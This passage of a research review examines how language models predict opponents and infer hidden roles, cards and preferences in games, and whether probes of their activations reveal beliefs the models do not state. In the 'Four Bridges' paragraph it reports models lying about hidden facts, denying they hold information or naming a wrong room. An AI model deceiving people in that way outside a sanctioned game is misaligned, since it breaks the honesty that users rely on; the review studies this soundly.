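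GPT-5.4's gain as hider does not prove that it learned to forecast the order-2 program. The live matches ran with its reasoning turned off, while the forecasting tests used medium reasoning effort and recorded games. Xie and colleagues did not check whether the forecasts it wrote during the live matches were accurate. Writing out the steps may have helped in some other way, for instance by making its moves less regular.

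### Predicting players with human motives

Programs with explicit beliefs are unlike most opponents a language model has read about, so a model might do better in games that reflect familiar human motives. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several recent open and closed models on two such games from cognitive science.

In the Social Prediction Game, the forecaster watches one player in encounters with a series of strangers and predicts whether the player will cooperate or defect. Two payoffs change between encounters: the reward for defecting against someone who cooperates, and the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects. A greedy player defects when the first is high, and a risk-averse player defects when the second is low. The same player may therefore cooperate in one encounter and defect in the next without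 any change of motive.

Shrestha and colleagues found that the best models came close to human accuracy in predicting players with human motives. But the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds. They also failed to apply what they had seen of a player to the inspection game, in which an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection and an employee decides whether to work. Someone who recognises that an employee is greedy should expect shirking, while a risk-averse employee will probably work to avoid being caught.

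*Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior* (Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of human accuracy, based on 127 people aged 10 to 20. Each player appeared in 16 encounters and cooperated in exactly half of them, so counting past moves gives an accuracy of about 50%. Participants averaged 74.5% on the greedy and risk-averse players, and 42.4% on two artificial players who did the reverse of what greed or risk aversion would suggest. Participants' accuracy rose over the 16 encounters.

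The 74.5% figure is not strong evidence that people identify motives, because a forecaster can reach it without learning anything about the individual. Someone who assumes that everybody is greedy will predict the greedy player correctly every time and the risk-averse player about half the time, for an average of 75%. They are right about the risk-averse player that often because the two motives lead to the same move in half of the encounters.

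Near-human accuracy on this task is thus possible with a sensible general view of how people behave, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about that. The lack of improvement over rounds is more informative than the accuracy. Forecasts that draw on what the model learns about a particular player should improve as the record grows, as the adolescents' forecasts did. The language models' forecasts beat counting, but apparently because they reflected the situation and people's usual motives, with little sign that the models were learning about the individual player.

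### Watching rock-paper-scissors

A forecaster has much less to work with when it sees only a record of moves and the payoffs never change. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had three models watch two programs play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. After ten warm-up rounds, the models had to pick each program's strategy from a list of 19, and could look back at no more than 50 rounds. Some strategies chose moves at random in fixed proportions, while others reacted to the opponent.

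The researchers measured the share of rounds in which the model named both strategies correctly. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half rock, against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two different fixed mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One player reacts to the other | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

The models' explanations make the errors fairly easy to follow. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, counted the moves and looked for the closest mixture on the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often counted correctly but switched between neighbouring labels. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself. In one case it wrote that a player preferred paper, then concluded that the player was biased towards rock. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts also hardly changed as evidence came in.

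Wang and Liu don't compare these scores with those of a program that counts moves, but such a program would also have made mistakes. In the match between two mixtures, one player chose paper half the time, scissors a third and rock a sixth. Another strategy on the list chose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. The two strategies differ by only 8 percentage points on rock and on scissors, and the frequencies observed over 50 rounds typically vary by 5 to 7 points by chance. So o3's 41.5% may be close to what careful counting can achieve. Since o3 was itself counting, the result gives no reason to think it did anything more.

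The near-zero scores in the last match are weak evidence about whether the models could recognise a reactive opponent. They look like a failure to notice that one player's move depended on the other's previous move, which counting would also miss. But a round was scored as correct only if the model named both players correctly, and Wang and Liu describe the non-reacting player inconsistently. In one place it has the same proportions as another strategy on the list, which would make the two impossible to tell apart, and elsewhere it plays each move a third of the time.

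### Predicting an unfamiliar AI agent

In negotiation, a forecaster can use the opponent's messages and offers as well as its past decisions. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (May 2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested whether a model could use a few earlier games to predict what an unfamiliar AI agent would do next. The agents came from a December 2025 student competition in which 34 teams built bargaining programs around Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite. Revised entries counted as separate agents, for a total of 91.

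The agents played two games. In one, they took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which usually lost value with delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of an item. The forecaster saw the current game and up to 16 complete earlier games by the same agent. It predicted either whether the agent would accept an offer or what offer the agent would make next.

The general-purpose forecaster was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. For acceptances, Shapira and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an offer the agent accepts than to one it rejects. Chance is 0.5, and a forecaster that only counts how often an agent accepts also scores 0.5, because it gives every offer the same probability. After 16 earlier games, Gemini scored 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in price negotiation.

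Gemini clearly beat counting here, though some of its success must come from the obvious fact that agents prefer better offers. A small model trained on games between 13 other language models did slightly better, at 0.79 and 0.80, using the game state and message text. Adding the internal activations of small language models raised the best scores to 0.83 and 0.85.

In price negotiation, Gemini's score rose from 0.49 with no earlier games by the opponent to 0.68 with two and 0.79 with 16. This is the best evidence in these studies that a general-purpose model's forecasts improve with a record of the opponent. But part of the improvement may come from learning how such negotiations usually go, so the evidence would be stronger with a control in which Gemini read 16 games by a different agent.

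Gemini was much worse at predicting the size of the next offer. Shapira and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average of the actual offers. With no earlier games, Gemini's median R² in price negotiation was −8.0, so its squared error was nine times that of always guessing the average. With 16 earlier games, its median was 0.51 in price negotiation but still −0.3 in bargaining. The trained model without the internal activations scored 0.86 in price negotiation and 0.62 in bargaining. Given only the agent's identity, it could do little more than predict that agent's usual offer, and it scored −0.06 and −0.04 respectively.

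Shapira and colleagues describe Gemini's numbers as plausible but poorly calibrated, and suggest that generating text one token at a time is a bad way to estimate a quantity. In a pilot with five agents per game, turning thinking on raised the acceptance score after 16 games from 0.73 to 0.81 in bargaining, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 in price negotiation. With so few agents, these results are weak evidence about the effect of thinking. The researchers did not run the thinking version on the full set because of the cost.

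### Which forecasts beat counting

| What the model predicts | Model and setting | Compared with counting past moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hide-and-seek program's belief (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Worse |
| A hide-and-seek program's next move (Xie and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Not reported |
| Choices that follow human motives (Shrestha and colleagues) | Several recent models | Better, but no improvement over rounds |
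| Fixed mixtures in rock-paper-scissors (Wang and Liu) | o3 | Probably no better |
| Whether an AI agent accepts an offer (Shapira and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | Better |
| An AI agent's next offer, price negotiation (Shapira and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | Better after 16 games |
| An AI agent's next offer, bargaining (Shapira and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | Worse |

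The forecasts that beat a simple count of past moves all came from situations where the payoffs or the current offer make it easier to guess what a reasonable player would do. When the sequence of moves is the only evidence, none of these studies shows a general-purpose model beating that count. This may be partly because of the models tested, since even GPT-5.4 is now behind the best available. For these models, though, a good forecast seems to depend more on knowing how players generally behave than on having learned about the particular opponent.

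## Inferring hidden cards, roles, preferences and pieces

A player who forecasts an opponent's next move learns the answer a moment later. A hidden role or preference may stay hidden until the game ends, so a player can hold a wrong belief throughout and never find out. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game the hidden fact was an estimate inside a program, and GPT-5.4 did worse at guessing it than a constant guess. Most games hide something more concrete, and researchers have tested models on secret roles, bargaining preferences and a disguised chess piece. (Work on hidden cards relies largely on probes, which bear more on whether models use what they infer.)

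### How researchers collect and score beliefs

As with forecasts, researchers may ask a model for its belief in the same answer as its move, in a copy of the conversation, or partway through a recorded game. They can score every answer because the game software records the hidden information.

The natural baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every possibility the same probability. Suppose seven people play a game with two secret Mafia members. An innocent player who has learned nothing should give each of the other six a 1/3 chance of being Mafia. A player who called all six innocent would be right about four of them, so 67% accuracy doesn't show that a player has inferred anything. Some studies instead report recall, the share of Mafia members whom a player identifies. But a player who accuses everybody has 100% recall, so recall is hard to interpret without the number of innocent players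 accused.

When there are many possibilities, confident mistakes dominate the Brier score. If one of 16 chess pieces is secretly special, a uniform guess gives each piece a probability of 1/16. For an ordinary piece, the penalty for that guess is 0.004, while the penalty for a guess of 70% is 0.49, more than a hundred times as much.

### A royal piece that moves in secret

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested beliefs with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that holds royal status. The king holds it at first. From their fourth turn, players may secretly transfer it to any of their other pieces without using up a turn, and they may do so again after 15 more moves. The software logs every transfer, so Joshi could check after the game which piece had been royal at any point.

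On each turn the model saw the board, its earlier moves and its royal piece. It returned a move and a short list of squares that might hold the enemy's royal piece, with a probability for each and the remaining probability assigned to all other pieces. The opponent was a simple chess program with a fixed policy.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made 62 captures on squares that it had given a more than 50% chance of holding a royal piece. If those probabilities had been right, at least 31 of the captured pieces should have been royal, but only one was. Joshi found none in a first batch of 22 captures and one in a second batch of 40, which he ran to check the result. In the first batch, the model's Brier score for all its captures was 0.145, against 0.020 for a uniform guess (lower is better).

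Captures are a biased sample, however, because a piece that the model can take is less likely to be the royal one. The uniform guess scored 0.020, which means that only about 2% of captured pieces were royal. It would have scored about 0.06 or more if captured pieces had been royal as often as it implies. Flash-Lite's hit rate of 1.6% is therefore close to what any captures in these games would have achieved, and its error is in its confidence.

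The model may have made that error by assuming the king was royal and capturing it whenever it could. A royal king has to get out of check, as in ordinary chess, so the model can only capture a king that has lost its royal status. A model playing this way would be confident and wrong every time. Joshi doesn't say which pieces the 62 captures took, so this is a guess. If it is right, the model missed a conclusive clue, since a king left open to capture proves that another piece is royal.

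Joshi avoided the bias in captures by scoring every square the model named on every turn after the opening. He left out the opening turns, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. Flash-Lite's Brier score was worse than the uniform guess by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second, and the gap grew to about 0.1 when he also left out the next few turns. An earlier analysis that included the opening had put the model level with the uniform guess, because the model got credit for a fact stated in the rules. These scores cover only valid answers, which fell from 86% of turns early in the game to 48% in the middle.

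The task was also very hard. The opponent timed its transfers almost at random, and none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat uniform guessing, even a program with access to the game's internal state. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Flash-Lite is bad at finding the royal piece, but good evidence that it is overconfident about where the piece is.

The other models did better, on very small samples:

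| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Correct captures at over 50% confidence | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 (2%) | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22–79% |

A larger reasoning budget may have helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's four hits in eight are compatible with good calibration. That rate is also far above 2%, so the model may have had some information about the pieces it took, although its captures may have differed from Flash-Lite's. Joshi scored every turn only for Flash-Lite.

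Flash-Lite may simply be overconfident in general. Joshi cites a separate benchmark that ranks it last of 15 models for calibration on general questions. He replies that general overconfidence would show up everywhere, whereas 99.3% of the gap in the first batch came from the confident captures. This argument isn't convincing, because a few confident mistakes would dominate the Brier score of any overconfident model in a game with this many pieces.

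Most of the model's captures had little to do with its stated beliefs about where the royal piece was. When it named at least two possible squares and made a capture, the captured piece was on one of those squares in 24 of 91 cases, about what chance would produce. In one game it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then took a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, and the model won.

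### Finding the Mafia

Werewolf and Mafia are versions of the same party game. A few players form a secret team whose members know one another and kill someone each night. Each day, everybody talks and then votes to expel a suspect, and the majority wins by expelling the whole team. Players have to infer who is on the team mostly from what others say, and some of them are lying.

Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, asked questions in copies of each player's conversation after every public message in seven-player games. The questions don't seem to have changed the play, since the Mafia won 84 of 120 games with them and 89 of 120 without. The results below are for players outside the Mafia.

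| | DeepSeek, 30 games | DeepSeek, 10 other games | GPT-4o-mini, 74 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of Mafia members in round 2 | 62.5% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Average confidence, where 80% or more | 89.6% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of those confident answers | 61.4% | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| Votes for the player's top suspect | 176 of 204 | 28 of 47 | 452 of 456 |

In the main DeepSeek batch, recall rose from 1.5% in the opening round to 62.5% in round 2. Much of the rise came from the players guessing more often. In the opening round they answered "unknown" for 91.6% of roles, although naming two of the six other players at random would have given a recall of 33%. Karpov and colleagues also don't report how many innocent players the models accused in round 2, and only 20 of the 30 games lasted that long. The figures for confident answers are easier to interpret, and they show that when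 these models were about 90% sure of a role, they were wrong nearly four times in ten.

The models were also poor at judging what others thought of them. They predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, but the other players' answers showed suspicion only 420 times.

Early in a game, a stated belief may reflect little or no actual belief. Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points and compared the answers from each point in pairs. During introductions, the two answers named different top suspects in 30 of 40 pairs. During discussion and voting, the answers agreed in all 30 pairs, but these came from only three points.

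*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tests models on a much simpler version of the game. The culprit and a detective who knows his identity both try to persuade one villager, who has to choose between them. A villager who guessed would be right half the time. Over 14,000 games with ten models, Grok 3 Mini as the villager chose correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%.

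Sonnet 4's apparent complete failure to detect a liar may partly be a failure to act on correct beliefs. In a game that Costa and Vicente give as an example of failed detection, the detective said outright that she had investigated the culprit. Sonnet 4 replied that it was leaning towards believing her, then voted against her. Scoring the model's beliefs separately from its votes would show whether this happened often.

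Training on these games can improve role inference a good deal. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), training raised the open model Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at guessing players' teams in Avalon, a related game, from about 55% to 78%. Before training, the small model had evidently not been using some of the useful evidence in the games, and, as in the hide-and-seek study, it needed practice on the same task to do so.

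### Detecting lies and telling them

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured whether Werewolf players could detect deceptive statements. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it. The study reports that these judgements were 52% accurate.

That figure measures accuracy at detecting deceptive statements, not at finding werewolves. Werewolves labelled 76% of their own statements deceptive, but ordinary villagers labelled 71% of theirs deceptive too, partly because they counted hedging and leaving things out. Even a player who detected every deceptive statement would therefore learn very little about who was a werewolf. About 72% of the judgements concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive, so always answering "deceptive" would have scored higher than the models did.

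The study also has internal inconsistencies. Its published counts give an accuracy of 57%, not 52%. Agarwal and colleagues mention 7,320 statements in the summary, but their results by role cover 324, or about ten games' worth. They report that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%, which would mean that discussion helps. But in their other results, the doctor, who is on the villagers' side, attracts more suspicion on average than the werewolves. They also don't name the model, so the study provides little evidence about how well any particular model infers roles.

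Telling a lie requires less inference than catching one, since the liar already knows the hidden fact. Costa and Vicente treat the two as separate skills, along with the detective's skill at revealing the truth. If p is the culprit's chance of winning, their formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the culprit's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. When v is 0, the villager's vote is a coin toss, however skilled the other two are. On combinations of models not used to fit the formula, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. A model's win rate as the culprit therefore depends on which model plays the villager, and doesn't measure how well it would detect lies itself.

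Recent models can lie about hidden facts. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player privately learns which of several rooms carries a points penalty. In one run, Claude Fable 5 denied having the information, noting privately that this would spread the players out and leave one of them with the penalty. In another, it named the wrong room. Grok 4.6 also denied knowing, while Claude Opus 5 revealed the room to build trust. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each model lies.

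### Suspicious behaviour and hidden motives

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to the game of Werewolf. The Jester wins if the others vote him out, so he tries to look guilty. In ordinary Werewolf, a player can do well by voting for whoever sounds most nervous, but the Jester makes this a bad strategy. The games had ten players, including two werewolves.

When GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, played every seat, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester. In games with a Jester, the villagers won 35% (95% confidence interval 19% to 54%) and the Jester won 58%. Mittal concludes that the model detects suspicious behaviour but does not infer why a player might want to look suspicious.

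Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a wrong vote that used to eliminate one innocent player can now lose the villagers the game. But the size of the drop fits Mittal's explanation well. If the villagers notice three players acting oddly, can't tell the Jester from the two werewolves, and expel the three in random order, both werewolves will go before the Jester one time in three. This estimate ignores the night kills, but it is very close to the 35% of games the villagers won. The werewolves know who their teammate is, so any other player who acts suspiciously must be either the Jester or an innocent player. Yet in 60% to 70% of games in the main runs, GPT-4.1's werewolves also voted the Jester out on the first day and lost.

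Accusations also test this ability, since a listener has to consider why the accuser is making them. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 versions of open models rate players in recorded games on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf). Before an accusation was introduced, the smallest models rated true werewolves 0.8 points higher than villagers, and models with more than 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points higher. The models could therefore pick up some evidence from the game, but not much.

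When a player the model trusted accused someone, the model's suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues interpret this as credulity, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model can't see the accuser's role, and somebody who trusts two people equally should usually give their accusations similar weight. If the model made a mistake, it was in trusting the werewolf. The results for distrusted accusers are more informative. When a werewolf the model already suspected made the accusation, the smallest models still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the target, while those with at least 30 billion parameters became 0.12 points less suspicious. The larger models also grew more suspicious of the accuser, as one would expect from a listener who considers the accuser's motives.

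### Whether votes follow beliefs

In *MafiaScope*'s main batch, 86% of votes went to the player the voter had just ranked most suspicious, compared with 23.5% for random voting. GPT-4o-mini's votes matched its rankings 99% of the time, even though it was much worse at identifying the Mafia. A close match between beliefs and votes therefore doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examined more thoroughly whether models' stated beliefs match their decisions, using nine models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model read transcripts of Werewolf games between leading models, then answered 16 separate questions about one player. Some asked for the probability that the player was a werewolf, and others asked whether the model would vote the player out or accept a bet at given odds. If the same belief underlies all the answers, the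 stated probabilities should predict the decisions.

For the most capable models, predictions based on an estimate of the model's underlying belief put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time across Werewolf and two unrelated tasks, where chance is 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models' answers were much less consistent, and often changed when Smolin and Wilder reworded the same decision as a bet. All the votes were hypothetical, but the results suggest that asking a strong model for a probability is a reasonable way to measure its belief.

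The belief may still depend on how the model happened to reason. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that differences between these lines accounted for about half of the variation in the final probabilities.

Models may be less likely to act on beliefs that another system calculates for them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a separate program track role probabilities and add them to the players' prompts. The players' actions agreed with those probabilities only about 21% of the time, yet the villagers' side won 39.0% of games instead of 20.5%. Giving the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers, so better-informed voting can't be the whole explanation. The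 paper does not establish the cause.

None of these studies reports how accurately the newest models identify werewolves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, from February 2026, describes leading models noticing when a player's votes contradict his public claims. But the company's Werewolf leaderboard ranks models by results, which also depend on how well they persuade and their teammates' play. Smolin and Wilder compared GPT-5.6 Terra's beliefs with its decisions but did not publish its accuracy.

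### Preferences in a negotiation

Negotiators usually care about some issues more than others, and prefer some options to others within each issue. Someone planning a shared holiday may care more about the destination than the hotel, and prefer Paris to Berlin. Researchers represent this by giving each issue a weight and each option a value. A package is worth the sum of weight × value over the issues, and the other side has to infer the weights and values from the offers it receives.

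*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Dogru and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with two classical estimators. The simpler estimator gives an issue more weight each time the opponent leaves it unchanged between offers, and values an option by how often the opponent asks for it. The offers came from 60 negotiations between bargaining programs, each limited to 20 rounds.

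The researchers used each set of inferred preferences to score every possible agreement. They then measured how well the resulting ranking matched the true one (1 is a perfect match, and a random order averages 0) and how far the scores were from the true values on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the best result from each group.

| Scenario | Ranking, best language model | Ranking, best classical | Error, best language model | Error, best classical |
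| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Holiday | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Fruit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Island | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Comparing the best of eight language models with the best of only two classical estimators favors the language models. In the car scenario, all eight ranked the agreements at least as well as both classical methods, but in the holiday scenario only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o beat the simpler classical method. The classical methods were clearly better at ranking in the island scenario, where the two sides' interests conflict most. No language model was best in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest error in the island scenario but a larger error than both classical methods in the car scenario.

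The prompt also gave the models a rule for interpreting offers: early offers reflect what the opponent really wants, later ones show concessions, and an issue the opponent seldom changes is important. The simpler classical method relies on much the same assumptions, and the bargaining programs generally behaved that way. The models therefore had to apply a given rule to a short list of offers, but did not have to work out how the opponent bargained. Kuru and colleagues did not test an opponent who made misleading early offers, against whom the rule would fail.

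### Evidence and overconfidence

How well the models did depended heavily on the evidence the opponent provided. A misleading offer is risky because the other side may accept it, and the language models needed only a short series of offers to infer preferences about as well as standard estimators. Lying in conversation carries little risk, and in the Mafia games one model could infer roles no better than chance while another did well above chance from the same conversation. In the chess variant, the opponent revealed almost nothing, so the best answer was usually "I don't know".

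The models checked most closely for calibration, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, were all badly overconfident. The strongest models of late 2026 have had no comparable check, and it would matter more for them. If their decisions follow their stated beliefs as closely as Smolin and Wilder found, an overconfident belief will more reliably lead to a bad vote.

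## Whether models act on what they have inferred

Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' hypothetical votes in Werewolf largely follow the probabilities the models state. But those probabilities are also generated text, and a model may have better information than it writes down or may choose its move on some other basis. Testing this requires reading information from inside the model.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests three open models from 2024 and 2025: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. It reports that the models' internal activations contain better information about the opponent than their answers do, and that the models play worse than that information would allow.

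### Reading a belief from a model's activations

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from them. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model named its move, to predict facts hidden from the model. Most of the probes were linear, meaning they only computed weighted sums of the activations. The researchers also gave the model the same game record and asked it to state those facts in words.

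The experiments used three games. In the repeated matrix games, two players choose between moves A and B, and the model sees the payoffs and a record of up to 30 rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer. The software also generated the model's own past moves at random, so this is a fixed-history test. The second game expands Kuhn poker to three players, 20 cards and three rounds of betting, and the model has to infer an opponent's card. In the third, the Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player says one related word, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

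### What the models inferred but did not state

The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, the poker card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word, probably because it required a different method. The possible words change from game to game, so the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word.

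In the other cases, the comparison favours the probes. Each matrix-game probe was trained on 2,600 other labelled games, and the poker probes on 1,300 hands, while the models were given no such examples. Suppose the record shows one round, in which the opponent played A. A model that reports the observed frequency will put the chance of A at 100%. The best estimate is 67% if all strategies were equally likely at the start, and a probe can learn this from its training games. Part of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training in estimation rather than from knowledge that the model failed to state.

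The gap may be small for the strongest models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for it without probes, in simulated medical diagnosis. If a model's decisions help predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for its stated probability, the model has information that it did not state. The paper found such information, but only a little in the best models.

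Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether models could combine several inferences. The prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it faced. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A. In the second, each type had separate probabilities for red and blue rounds, so the model had to keep two counts. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to derive each type's equilibrium strategy before comparing these strategies with the opponent's record of play.

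For the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the simplest version, but less than 65% of the time in the second. In the third version, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected by chance. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate. More complex probes showed the same decline, so the decline does not seem to be due only to the limits of linear probes. The second version also seems to offer enough evidence to identify the type, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, did better on it than on the simplest version.

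The researchers checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training a linear predictor directly on the payoffs and moves given to Llama. This predictor estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the activations held little more information about strategy than a count of past moves. But the predictor did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did clearly better, so Llama must have done some of that computation itself.

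In round 15, a probe could quickly learn to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations, but needed much more training to recover those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by changing its behaviour midway through a game, but they did not test this. They measured how fast a probe learns, which does not show that Llama had lost information about the middle rounds.

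### How far a belief should move

A player who keeps a belief about an opponent should revise it by the right amount after each move. Suppose the opponent is one of two types. The first plays A with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.4. If p is your belief that you face the first type, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), using natural logarithms. By Bayes' rule, seeing A should change them by:

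log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69

If you start at 50%, your belief should rise to 67%. Moving only to 60% changes the log-odds by 0.41, which is an under-reaction. Seeing B should change the log-odds by log(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.10, which takes you from 50% down to 25%.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between the changes a model makes to its log-odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient ignores the overall size of the changes, so a model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating the actual changes to the required ones, which is 1 when the changes are the right size and lower when the model under-reacts.

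In the first rounds of the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount. The coherence of internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and the Chameleon. The slope also fell, so the models were reacting less and less to new evidence. Stated beliefs started out less coherent than internal ones and also got worse. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less coherent too, but more slowly.

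Some of this decline may come from measuring belief changes in log-odds. Moving from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. Late in a game, a player with good evidence is often close to certain, so a small error in the probe or rounding in the model's answers can hide a correct update. Under-reacting at that point also has little effect on play, because beliefs of 98% and 99% usually lead to the same move. The finding would matter more if coherence fell just as much in games where the evidence was still balanced, but Sobotka and colleagues do not report that comparison.

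### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can recover information that plays no part in a model's choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks for which a certain linguistic feature was useless, and found that probes recovered the feature about as well as when it was useful.

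A probe may also learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes scored 97.5% on real linguistic labels and 91.9% on labels randomly assigned to words. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this problem with a measure that penalises probes for needing a lot of training data. A score of 1 means that the activations don't help to identify the opponent's type. Llama scored 1.85, Qwen3 1.82 and gpt-oss 1.20, so all three models' activations contained information about the opponent's type, though gpt-oss's contained much less.

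Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information by steering, which means changing the model's activations without changing the prompt. If a probe has found a direction in the activations that represents an opponent who usually plays A, adding that direction should make the model play as if it faced such an opponent. Sobotka and colleagues compared the steered model's move probabilities with its probabilities when the record actually showed such an opponent.

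In the matrix games, steering moved the models' play closer to this target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it did so in about 50% of trials. Steering also performed at chance in the Chameleon, but there the researchers had to use the same untrained word representations that had worked poorly as probes.

The matrix-game result is good evidence that the directions the probes found have some influence on play. Why the influence is weak is less clear. The model may make poor use of its belief, or it may rely mainly on some other representation of the opponent that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues reply that in either case, if the model plays worse than the information found by the probe allows, it has failed to use that information well. Every part of the network that reads the activations starts with a linear operation,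 so it can easily access whatever a linear probe finds.

That definition of the gap is reasonable, but it requires little for something to count as a belief. In the matrix games, the "belief" about the opponent's strategy may be little more than a count of moves in the activations. Failing to use that count is different from failing to act on a conclusion the model has reached.

### How much the gap costs

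Sobotka and colleagues' main evidence for the second gap doesn't depend on steering. For 1,000 matrix games, they calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best response to the opponent strategy the probe decoded from its activations. Choosing this way would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best response to the opponent's true strategy. Best responses to the probe's estimate would have covered nearly all the rest.

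The 95% figure counts any gain, however small. For example, a model that gives the right move a probability of 99% would earn slightly more by giving it 100%. The researchers report that the conclusion holds when they count only the model's most likely move, so these small gains are not the main problem.

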